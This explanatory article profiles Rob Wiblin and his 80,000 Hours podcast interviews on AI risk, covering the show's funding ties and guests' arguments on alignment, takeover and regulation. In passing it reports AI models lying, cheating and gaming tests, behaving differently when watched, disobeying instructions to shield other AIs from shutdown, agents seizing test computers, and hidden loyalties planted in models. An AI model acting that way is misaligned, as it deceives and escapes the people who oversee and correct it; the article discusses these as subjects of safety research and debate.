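# Rob Wiblin: his 80,000 Hours interviews on AI and his views on AI risk

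## Who is Rob Wiblin, and how does he interview people about AI?

Rob Wiblin is an interviewer and essayist who trained as an economist in Australia. He hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which he launched in 2017 and where he has interviewed many of the people who build advanced AI, study its dangers or try to regulate it. His employer, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The organization is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In 2026 Wiblin also began publishing his own essays on when advanced AI will arrive and what governments should do about it.

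AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, told Wiblin (2017) in the podcast's third episode that he preferred to talk about AGI. He was sure it would come eventually, but said nobody knew whether a machine would then go far beyond human level. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Amodei gave the example of an AI player in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. The best way to score was to loop around a small lagoon full of targets and never finish the race.

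### Career and podcast

Wiblin studied genetics and economics at the Australian National University and graduated top of his class. He then worked as a research economist for several Australian government agencies, including the Treasury, according to Giving What We Can's *Rob Wiblin*. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, recruited him to do research and, according to ANU's *Robert Wiblin*, quickly made him executive director. In 2015 he moved to 80,000 Hours to run its research, and in 2017 he started its podcast, which he has hosted ever since (80,000 Hours' *Author archive* gives both dates). 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists him as "Founder and Host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast". Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill co-founded the organisation itself.

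Wiblin opened the Amodei episode, one of the show's early ones, by apologising for his sound quality and telling listeners that the team was still working out what a podcast could do for them. AI was one of many subjects the show covered. The next week's guest was due to be a quantitative trader talking about earning money to give away, and as late as 2022 the show interviewed a philosopher who argued that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves.

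Wiblin had made few AI episodes partly because he didn't enjoy making them. He told his co-host Luisa Rodriguez this in August 2023, in a conversation they later released as *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025). He found the topic frightening and put it off until ChatGPT and the progress around it made him cover it. He then recorded about eight AI interviews in a row, and was "kind of down" for a couple of months while he did the reading.

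In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, and the podcast team planned to make about four in five episodes about AI. Some long-standing listeners complained that the show had become narrow and repetitive. The shift has since gone further, and the eight most recent releases that 80,000 Hours listed in late November 2026 were all about AI. 80,000 Hours still describes the show as in-depth conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", but the line at the top of the same page now mentions only artificial intelligence.

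Interviews usually run two to four hours, and 80,000 Hours publishes full transcripts. Some are longer. The last chapter of a 2025 conversation with Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic starts at four hours and 22 minutes. Wiblin now shares hosting with three colleagues. Rodriguez was previously MacAskill's chief of staff, Zershaaneh Qureshi came from AI safety research, and Tom Reed worked at the research group GovAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

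Wiblin does less of the interviewing than listeners might expect. He conducted only one of the interviews in those eight releases, the one with Karnofsky, and it was a rerun. The others included an interview by Reed, two solo videos by Rodriguez, a set of lectures that Wiblin introduced, and his own video essay on what the new US Congress could do about AI. Listeners used to have to infer Wiblin's views from his questions, but he now often states them directly.

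### How he questions a guest

Wiblin told Rodriguez that he tries to hold back his opinions in interviews and that he is not an expert on AI. Rodriguez estimated that preparation takes about a week per interview. Wiblin compared hosts to bowerbirds, which collect bright objects from all over. A researcher who spends every day on one technical problem has no time to follow policy, so a host who reads a bit of everything may find it easier to see the whole picture. This argument is fair, but it depends on what the host picks up, and Wiblin said in the same conversation that his own instinct was to be pretty worried.

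Wiblin asks some questions year after year, including whether the danger from AI is real. About twenty minutes into the 2017 interview, he asked Amodei whether people were exaggerating the risks and might delay something very useful. Amodei thought safety had perhaps a better than even chance of turning out to be manageable, but he wouldn't call the worry overblown even if it did.

Wiblin also likes to have guests argue against themselves. In 2024 he interviewed Nick Joseph, who ran the Anthropic team that does the main training of its models, and asked for his biggest reservations about the safety policy he had come to defend. Joseph said that testers might not try hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and that there might be dangers nobody had thought to test for. Wiblin used a variant of the question in 2023, when he asked Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, what view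 people might wrongly think she held. He asked it again after each answer. Cotra first said she didn't share the popular worry that AI will fail to understand what humans want. She expected AI to understand us very well, and was worried for that reason. This kind of question is useful because listeners who mistake a guest's position will misunderstand the rest of the interview.

Wiblin asks people from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, what would make their company stop. He put several versions of this question to Joseph, and to Karnofsky in 80,000 Hours' *#226* (2025). Nearly every interview also covers what a listener could do. In 2017, Amodei advised listeners to take a model from a recent paper and try to build it quickly, to test whether they like the work. Joseph suggested writing up a way that AI could cause harm, building a test for it and posting both online.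 Karnofsky proposed 39 projects. Asking for this advice fits the purpose of 80,000 Hours, but people who make a show partly to recruit others into a field have a reason to find that field's concerns convincing.

Wiblin's interviewing has changed most in how hard he pushes his guests. In 2017 he often finished Amodei's sentences in agreement. When Amodei said things might well turn out fine but began to add a qualification, Wiblin supplied it: "You don't want to count on it." He did make one argument of his own, from economics. He said a brilliant AI trying to understand recessions would still have to wait for data, because measurements arrive only so fast and you can't really run experiments on an economy. Amodei partly accepted this, but replied that such an AI might be able to design a better economy even if it never understood the present one.

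By 2024 Wiblin was arguing at length in his interviews. He and Joseph discussed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a written commitment to test each model for dangerous abilities and to have stricter precautions ready before training any model that has them. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its model of the time, Claude 3, at level 2, and had not yet settled what level 4 would involve. Wiblin had read the policy closely enough to ask about a clause that seemed to let Anthropic proceed with something dangerous if a less careful competitor was far enough ahead. Joseph called it a last resort, not a loophole. Wiblin had also asked for objections on Twitter, and he raised the most common one with Joseph, that no law stops Anthropic from dropping the policy when it matters.

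In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin discusses Anthropic's promise to protect a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by the most capable state hackers. The promise applies at the higher levels of the company's policy, and Anthropic admitted that it didn't know how to keep it. Wiblin said that when the company reaches those levels, it will have to choose between a long pause while the world solves computer security and a weaker policy that lets it keep selling models. He expected strong pressure to weaken the policy.

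Joseph first answered that Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and, if that failed, make the case to governments and other companies that the danger was serious. He added that people don't have to follow their incentives, and pointed out that Wiblin could probably earn more doing something other than a podcast.

Wiblin kept pressing after the guest had given the responsible answer, when many interviewers would have moved on. He asked the guest to suppose that security had improved, but not enough, and that months were going by. Other companies were less careful, and Anthropic had complained to the government, which might do nothing. Wiblin asked whether the choice would then be to take the risk or be "rendered irrelevant".

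Joseph's second answer was different. He said he didn't expect the policy to demand zero risk, because no one can get to zero, and there would always be some balance between security and productivity. He said Anthropic might not be able to train the model, and he called falling behind "just a risk", like the other ways a company can fail.

"We should pause" sounds like a rule. After the follow-up question, the position was that the company would have to judge how much risk is tolerable while its rivals pulled ahead, and accept that it might lose. This is more honest but less reassuring than the first answer, and listeners would not have heard it without the follow-up.

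About ten minutes later, Wiblin returned to the question of how much risk would be too much. He said that aviation engineers estimate the probability of a failure and compare it with a stated threshold, and asked why Anthropic shouldn't publish its estimate of the yearly chance that someone steals the weights. Joseph thought such figures were useful inside the company but feared that outsiders would give them more authority than an expert's guess deserves. Wiblin said it would be a shame if Anthropic privately put the chance at 1%, 2% or 3% a year while governments heard "very unlikely" and took it to mean never. Joseph gave no estimate and replied that nobody could show where such a number came from. Wiblin then raised another objection himself, that a company acting in bad faith could always claim to be under the threshold.

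Wiblin tends to press on the logic of a position without blaming the person who holds it. After Joseph's second answer on security, Wiblin said that it might sound as if he was "having a go", told Joseph that he wasn't to blame, and concluded that neither Anthropic nor all the AI companies together could solve the problem, so governments would have to. Joseph agreed that many others had work to do but was more hopeful that clear evidence of danger would make a pause possible. Wiblin partly agreed, including himself among those who may underestimate how strongly the public and governments will react once a threat is plain. The conclusion at the end of a topic is often Wiblin's rather than the guest's, which is easy to miss when reading the transcripts.

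### Funding and ties to guests

By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations. More than £20 million of it came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. No other donor listed in 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* has given more than £2 million. Smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, in earlier years, Sam Bankman-Fried and his trading firm Alameda Research. The organisation says it has taken no corporate money in exchange for promotion.

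Coefficient Giving is also a large funder of AI safety work, so it can fund both Wiblin's show and the guest he is interviewing. This overlap goes back to the beginning of the podcast. In 2017, Wiblin asked Amodei who was backing OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Amodei gave three names, including Moskovitz, and Wiblin went straight on to a question about DeepMind. Alex Gordon-Brown, the trader Wiblin announced as his next guest, is also on the 80,000 Hours donor list, in the £100,000 to £400,000 bracket.

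Karnofsky is the most complicated case. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, and his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. According to the show notes, this gives him a big financial stake in the company and makes it impossible for others to see him as independent. Wiblin asked him directly whether he is biased, in a chapter of about four and a half minutes that comes more than three and a half hours into the interview. The notes also mention Karnofsky's past at Coefficient Giving, but not that it is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours does disclose this on its job board, where the funder's page also lists the interview with Karnofsky.

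It also appears in the notes to a *NonZero* podcast episode that the show republished in November 2026 on Wiblin's recommendation. In the episode, Jeremie Harris, who runs the company Gladstone AI, accuses the funder of discouraging outsiders from briefing Washington about AI and of fostering a culture in which grantees told it what it wanted to hear. So the show does carry criticism of its main funder, although someone else conducted this interview.

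80,000 Hours draws its board and advisers from the same circle as many of its guests. The board includes a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, an official of the UK's AI Security Institute and a former chief executive of METR, which helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Rohin Shah, who co-leads alignment work at Google DeepMind, is both an outside adviser and a past guest. As a result, Wiblin and his guests often share assumptions, and those are the ones an interviewer is least likely to question. This doesn't mean that anyone tells him what to ask.

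Some guests have been advised by 80,000 Hours itself. Joseph mentioned that it had contacted him years before and pushed him to work on safety directly. Wiblin hadn't realised how much influence the organisation had had, and asked what it was getting wrong. Joseph said that it steered people too much towards research and too little towards engineering. Wiblin remembered that two guests had made the same point in 2018, and said it was perhaps "a bit of a mistake" to have said so little about it since.

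## What have his guests argued about the dangers of AI?

Wiblin's guests have argued since the podcast's third episode about whether people can keep very capable AI aligned. Amodei was fairly hopeful in 2017, and so was Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with him at OpenAI and came on the show a year later. Christiano now thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would gain control over human institutions against people's will. Other guests think AI will probably not take over, or worry more about the people who would command an obedient AI.

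### Can people keep AI aligned?

In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei said that builders can give a system the wrong goal, as in the boat race, or give it the right goal but train it badly. His example of bad training was Google's photo-captioning software, which had learned mostly from pictures of animals and white people. It labelled a black user as a gorilla and gave no warning that the label might be unreliable. Amodei wanted to study present-day failures like these, where an experiment can show whether a fix works, and carry the fixes forward to AGI. Wiblin asked how such small problems connected to the long-term ones. Amodei admitted that powerful systems would almost certainly pose new dangers, but he was much less sure that anyone could identify them yet.

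He and Christiano had just published a method for addressing the wrong-goal problem. Nobody can write a formula for a good conversation, so they asked people to compare examples. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from these choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the AI is trained to behave in ways that program rates highly. As the AI improves, the person compares new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about half an hour of these comparisons.

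The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies use it to turn models that only predict text into chatbots. So Amodei was right that early safety research could be useful. But people can only reward what looks good to them, and he mentioned in passing that an AI might trick its judges. Cotra focused on this risk in her 2023 interview. She compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't reliably tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a crook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Wiblin in 2020 that the mistake was to give machines fixed goals at all. He wanted machines to stay unsure what people want, so that they would have a reason to let people switch them off.

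Christiano's 2018 interview was about how to judge work that is too hard for the judge. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives an argument in physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design blindly, or refuse and give up everything the AI could do that they don't understand. Christiano proposed to build up the overseers along with the AI:

1. Start with an AI weak enough for a person to check its work directly.
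2. Give that person many copies of the AI as assistants. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer them, and the person puts the answers together.
3. Train a new AI to give the answers that this team would give or approve. If it works, the result is a single fast model about as good as the whole slow team.
4. Replace the assistants with copies of the new model and repeat.

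The overseers should then always know more than the system they are training. The scheme depends on breaking hard questions into parts that make sense separately, and a physicist's hunch may not break down that way. Small errors could build up from round to round, and a model might behave well on the questions its overseers ask and badly on others. Christiano also needed the method to cost little more than ordinary training, because a company that spent heavily on safety would lose to one that didn't.

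Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, which would leave time for many rounds of checking. In his 80,000 Hours show notes, Wiblin called Christiano one of the smartest people he knew and said the interview was the top resource he would now recommend on the subject.

Jan Leike had a more ambitious version of this idea. In 2023 OpenAI put him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a "superalignment" team that was to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, or by mid-2027, as he said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, a share that would shrink as the company bought more. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that the effort was the best-resourced of its kind so far, but he overstated its share as over 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

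Leike told Wiblin that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that he didn't think anyone did. He wanted to align the next model, which is much easier, and have AI do most of the research on the ones after it. Wiblin raised critics' doubts that an AI good enough to do this research might already be dangerous, and that it could just as well speed up the work of making AI more powerful. Leike thought people could keep control by checking the research, because it is easier to recognise a good idea than to have one.

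Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, which was less than a year old. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to continue the work. OpenAI gave up on the team before anyone could learn whether the plan was sound. The original deadline is about seven months away.

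Handing alignment research to AI is still a popular idea. Shah told Wiblin that an AI able to speed up capabilities research should speed up alignment research about as much, if the company devotes the computing power to it. He was more worried about governance, which needs different skills and whose practitioners may not want AI's help. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio thinks handing alignment research to AI is reckless. He said in his 2026 interview that an untrustworthy AI could plant hidden flaws in its successors' code, in programs too complicated for people to read. A guest Reed interviewed in June 2026 thought the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence were broadly alike and might work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

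### How likely are bad goals?

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, gave the show's most thorough critique of the case for worrying about AI, in an episode hosted by Wiblin's then colleague Howie Lempel. Garfinkel criticized the argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that an AI could quickly go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If so, its makers would have one chance to get the goal right.

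Garfinkel doubted that AI would suddenly become much more capable. If it improves gradually, he argued, people will see faulty goals in weak systems and can work on them. He also thought it misleading to treat goals and abilities as separate, because engineers shape both in the same training. A house-cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust would wreck the furniture, so its makers would need a better way to tell it what they wanted before they had a useful cleaner. He added that even if most possible goals are dangerous, the ones engineers end up with may not be, just as engineers build aircraft that fly although most possible arrangements of the parts wouldn't.

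He still thought AI should be a priority. It could upset politics or entrench a bad social order even without rebelling, very few people were working on the risks, and a weak argument for a danger doesn't show that there is no danger. Events since then have only partly supported his objections. Faults did show up early, in chatbots that millions of people use, but companies have sold models that lie and cheat anyway because they are still useful enough.

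Shah's case is close to Garfinkel's, though he has much more evidence to explain. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin lists the main arguments for expecting catastrophe, including Cotra's and the fact that models already lie, scheme and game their tests. Shah thought these were strong enough to justify his career, but not to show that catastrophe was the likely outcome. Companies train models on tasks that last a week, or perhaps a month. A model might well learn to grab all the reward it can in that time, but Shah thought it would have no reason to take over the world unless it had much longer-term goals. He had looked into the published examples of scheming and thought many of them looked more like an AI playing the villain from a science fiction novel.

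Shah also raised a problem for his own side. A model might behave well only because it is too weak to win, and stop once it is strong enough, so safety methods have to keep working past a point that nobody can test in advance. For similar reasons, he was not very reassured by how pleasant today's models are. Wiblin left the subject after about ten minutes, saying that otherwise every episode would start to sound the same. That is understandable after so many interviews, but as a result he tested Shah's most important claim less than Shah's views on company policy.

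Bengio interprets similar experiments as evidence of hidden goals. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, he pointed to models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He didn't see how this would earn a model any reward, but a person might do the same for other people, so he suspected that models pick up such drives when they learn to imitate human writing. Wiblin was surprised, because he would have worried most about the later stage, in which companies deliberately train models to pursue goals. Bengio said he worried about both. He agreed that nobody can prove the companies' fixes will fail, but he considered even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable.

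Researchers might be able to find a model's hidden goals by examining its inner workings. Chris Olah explained that research to Wiblin in 2021. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, told him that its most ambitious version was probably dead. Bengio would rather build a different kind of model, which he calls Scientist AI. It would learn from roughly the same text as current models, but most statements would be labelled as things somebody said, and a small number, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, would be labelled as true. The model would have to find the facts that best explain why people said what they said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that a group holds a false belief. Anyone could then ask the model how probable a claim is, instead of asking what a person would say about it.

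Such a model would make predictions but have no preference about what happens. It could first be used to block other AIs' actions that it predicts would be harmful. Bengio hopes to develop it later into an agent. He says he can prove mathematically that the chance of such a system doing serious harm of its own accord is vanishingly small, but the proof requires training a model from scratch. He had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

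Wiblin's best objection was that a safety researcher might do more good by patching the models companies already have than by working on an elegant theory. If the current course carries a 50% risk of disaster, and fixing the stupidest mistakes would bring that down to 10%, even the best theory could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that the world should try both, at a small fraction of what companies now spend. Wiblin's argument is right if patching really does reduce the risk that much, but Bengio doubts it. He thinks a clever enough model will find its way around each patch, and notes that models already behave differently when they know they are being tested.

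Christiano was pessimistic in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which 80,000 Hours republished with an introduction by Wiblin. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that Christiano called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He said that even a president who wanted to stop the AI systems would then be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A few days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if companies skipped precautions that would slow them down.

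These figures are judgements rather than calculations, but they carry some weight because of who made them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he told Patel he was speaking for himself. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists several things that changed Christiano's mind, including the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month.

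The lectures differ most from Christiano's 2018 interview on timing and training. In 2018 he expected gradual change, but he now sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. His old scheme also relied on overseers being able to train out bad behaviour in each round. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that he now thinks training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. That would undermine the third step of the scheme, because the new AI would learn to fool the team instead of matching it. He told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the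 answer themselves while they are rapidly improving, which is close to what Leike proposed.

Christiano's evidence doesn't entirely refute Shah. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test, followed almost the same course as a real takeover attempt would. But the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely, and Shah argued that training on short tasks is unlikely to produce such ambition. The incident does show how much damage a model can do without that ambition.

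Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from thieves, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that wouldn't. He admits that few people share this view. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, which would be a reason to doubt that delay helps. Wiblin compared this to a student who will write the essay the night before, whenever it is due. If Christiano is right about the timing, those last years have begun, and delay would now help a great deal.

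### Who gains power if AI obeys?

Even if AI were perfectly aligned, there would still be the question of whom it obeys. Carl Shulman, a researcher who rarely gave interviews, spent two long episodes with Wiblin in 2024 discussing what a world with AGI would look like. He began with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, or a fraction of a cent of electricity an hour. If AI came anywhere near that efficiency, expert work would cost almost nothing, and robots could build the factories that build more robots. Wiblin asked why most economists don't expect this, and went through their objections one by one, including whether parents would accept robot nannies. Shulman thought that many of the objections depended on an unstated assumption that machines would never do physical work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, has also described on the show how quickly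 a robot economy might grow.

In such a world, the army could be robots too. Shulman pointed out that a coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. Robots that obey whoever controls them would remove this protection, so he wanted countries to build AI forces that won't take part in a coup, and to let rival parties inspect them.

In a 2025 interview, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officers with AI loyal to one person. A company or faction could build its own military force. An elected leader could use AI to gradually weaken courts and opponents. Davidson thought secret loyalties could underlie all three. Somebody inside an AI company could train a model to secretly serve them, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps build.

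Wiblin asked whether this was common sense or far-fetched. Davidson answered that no ruler has ever been able to govern alone, and that AI could change that by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need. He proposed that companies train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group get sole access to the best systems. Training models to refuse carries an unavoidable risk, because a model that refuses its commander's orders has to judge which orders are legitimate, and a model with bad judgement or bad goals could use the same freedom to resist a lawful shutdown.

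Bengio has moved towards Davidson's concern. He told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is now probably more likely than losing control of AI, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent loss of control. He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate one another, and to share the benefits. Christiano thinks people may not be able to tell the two dangers apart while they are happening. He has warned that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and sow confusion (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A person on the street wouldn't know whether to blame the AI or a government or company abusing it.

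### Should governments regulate yet?

In his interview, Shah opposed firm safety commitments by AI companies, partly because researchers keep changing their minds. Two or three years earlier, safety researchers had wanted to train models on plenty of writing about alignment so that AI could help with alignment research. Many would now filter it out, for fear of teaching a model how to play a malicious AI and which defences to expect. Wiblin replied that commitments let companies coordinate and give outsiders who don't trust them something specific to demand. Shah mainly answered that commitments don't work, because a company that wants to get out of one will. He had already seen Anthropic soften the wording of its responsible scaling policy. Before the episode came out, Anthropic released a third version that mostly dropped the word "commitment". Wiblin, who had warned Joseph about pressure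 to weaken the policy, interrupted the recording to tell listeners about the change.

Shah would prefer outside auditors with real access to the companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, made a related complaint about voluntary restraint in a 2025 interview, arguing that AI companies are locally reasonable but globally reckless. The show later excerpted the interview in its *2025 Highlight-o-thon*.

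Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued on the show in December 2025 against rushing to regulate AI. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he takes the threat of AI-designed bioweapons seriously. But he told Wiblin that nobody yet knows enough about the shape or economics of AI to govern it well. Early rules, he argued, might target rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, or create an agency that the industry captures, and laws are hard to undo. He preferred measures that would be useful in almost any future. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024, but supported a milder successor in 2025 after seeing what new reasoning models could do.

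Ball's argument is much stronger against writing detailed rules for a technology that will look different in two years than against building the means of enforcement now. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told Rodriguez in 2026 that "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". Another recent guest, Tom Milton, runs a British laboratory that designs tools for checking what AI chips are doing, and estimates that about 50 engineers in the world work on the problem. Inspectors could use such tools to confirm that a data centre is running existing models and not training new ones. Milton says that if the United States and China agreed next month to pause without these tools, they would have to shut their data centres down entirely.

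## Why does he treat AI risk as a career priority, and should worried people work at AI companies?

80,000 Hours treats a number like Milton's 50 engineers as a reason to change jobs. It uses a method to compare the world's problems, and has ranked AI first since 2016, when Wiblin ran its research.

### The case for working on AI

The method multiplies three quantities. Scale is the good that would come from solving, say, 1% of a problem. Solvability is how much of the problem goes away when the people and money devoted to it grow by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage that one more person adds to the people and money already devoted to it. One recruit adds 0.1% to a field of a thousand people and 0.0001% to a field of a million. If the two problems are equally large and solvable, the recruit to the smaller field does a thousand times as much good.

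In an article also released as a podcast episode, 80,000 Hours argues for the scale of AI risk in four steps: people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals; such systems may be inclined to seek power; they could succeed in disempowering humanity; and people might build them without enough safeguards despite the risks. Shah disputes the first step because he doubts that training on week-long tasks produces long-term goals. But someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it, would still end up with about a 6% chance of disaster. So it is consistent to think that AI will probably turn out fine and to work on the risk full time, as Shah does.

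The argument that AI risk is neglected is weaker than it used to be. 80,000 Hours estimated that a few hundred people worked on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, and a few thousand by 2025. If nothing else had changed, each newcomer to a field ten times larger would be about a tenth as useful.

Karnofsky thinks newcomers now have far more to do. For years, working on AI safety mostly meant theorising about alignment or trying to persuade other people to care. He told Wiblin in 2025 that there are now plenty of well-defined projects for people with ordinary skills, and that "you'll know if you solved it". METR has had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. That supports his view, although a field can be badly short of experienced people while many beginners compete for a few junior posts.

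Wiblin gave Karnofsky a simpler explanation of his worry. He said he takes "the YOLO approach to almost all technologies", letting people build them and fixing the problems as they come, with maybe two exceptions: human-level and superintelligent machines, and the creation of new diseases in order to study them. This makes his concern about AI more informative than the same concern from somebody who distrusts new technology in general. But it isn't enough to decide which job to take, because a person could want the world to be extremely careful with AI and still do more good as a nurse or a malaria researcher. The 80,000 Hours method connects the concern to a career choice, and it only works if extra people reduce the risk.

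### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

For nine years, 80,000 Hours ranked AI as the top problem but still gave advice on many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, while keeping its older articles and episodes online. Its main reasons were that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. It called the move a bet that might not succeed, but defended it as right "ex ante and in expectation", meaning given what it knew at the time and averaged over the possible outcomes.

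80,000 Hours expected some people to disagree because they had longer timelines or thought AI was less dangerous. It expected others to object because they thought the old, broad approach did more good, whatever their views on AI. I find no forecast that would settle the second objection.

 

People who come for advice on global health or climate change can discover AI through the site. Replying to critics, staff at 80,000 Hours conceded that a narrower organisation might reach fewer of these people, which could even reduce its effect on AI. They answered that staying broad would also have drawbacks, because they would miss new audiences and give a misleading picture of what they believed. The honesty argument is strong, because if the staff think AI matters most, a website that leads with malaria in order to steer visitors towards AI starts to look like a bait and switch. But people who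 work on malaria could still lose a source of recruits.

The website still covers much of the range of problems it used to. Its seven "core problems" begin with loss of control and extreme power concentration, but also include factory farming, global health and climate change. The careers menu leans more towards AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists nine AI career paths, from technical research to advocacy, ahead of everything else.

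Wiblin turned towards AI before his employer did, recording a run of AI interviews in 2023. The new strategy mainly gave the show more staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a new colleague took on increasing the show's output so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting, and started by recruiting more hosts.

The podcast team wants the show to influence what people do in their current jobs and where they choose to work. 80,000 Hours publishes tributes on the podcast's page, including one from listener Steven Bills, who says the show "substantially changed how I think about the entire world". Joseph credited the organisation with pushing him towards safety work, but it had done so by contacting him directly. Stories like these show that 80,000 Hours can change a career, but it is hard to measure how often the podcast does.

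A survey of people in AI safety could measure how many credit the podcast with their career choice, but it couldn't cleanly show cause. Anyone who listens to a four-hour interview about alignment is already unusually interested and might have found the field anyway. Many people hear the podcast, read the website and make friends in effective altruism at around the same time, and can't say which made the difference. The survey would also miss listeners who tried to enter the field and failed. A better test would offer help to a random half of a group of interested people and compare the careers of both halves some years later.

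### Should worried people take jobs at AI companies?

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours first published advice on whether people worried about AI risk should work at AI companies. Events over the following year made it more concerned about such jobs, so it revised the advice in May 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) concludes that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person.

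A month before the revision, the show released Wiblin's interview with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz said the 80,000 Hours guidelines were "very wrong". He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, directly advance the most dangerous capabilities, and said that a person who fears the result should not become one of them. He objected to taking a general job at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain influence or "career capital", the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more good later. He thought people could learn to work with AI in many other places. He also thought that a company changes its employees, so someone who joins to reform it probably won't be the same person three years later.

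He did make an exception for real safety jobs whose results wouldn't simply make models more capable. He also thought working at Anthropic might be acceptable for someone who had investigated the company and was willing to quit immediately if asked to do something harmful.

Wiblin defended the organisation's advice without claiming it was right. He said that the people 80,000 Hours consults usually agree on career questions, but on this one they were "all across the map", and some thought it insane to turn down almost any role at a leading AI company. He said he had no very strong view himself. He then argued the other side, saying that Christiano would have welcomed a general slowdown but doubted that slowing one company would achieve much. Wiblin also suggested that safety research had sped up because researchers finally had models that resembled the dangerous ones.

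Mowshowitz replied that people can't claim both that alignment research must wait for better models and that it is already going well. This was a good joke but a poor answer, since Wiblin was saying, without contradiction, that the research had improved because the models had.

Karnofsky made the case for joining Anthropic in two recording sessions in July 2025. He began with the conflict of interest his marriage creates. Nobody would have treated him as neutral at a nonprofit either, so he had less to lose than most by joining the company. He didn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work there.

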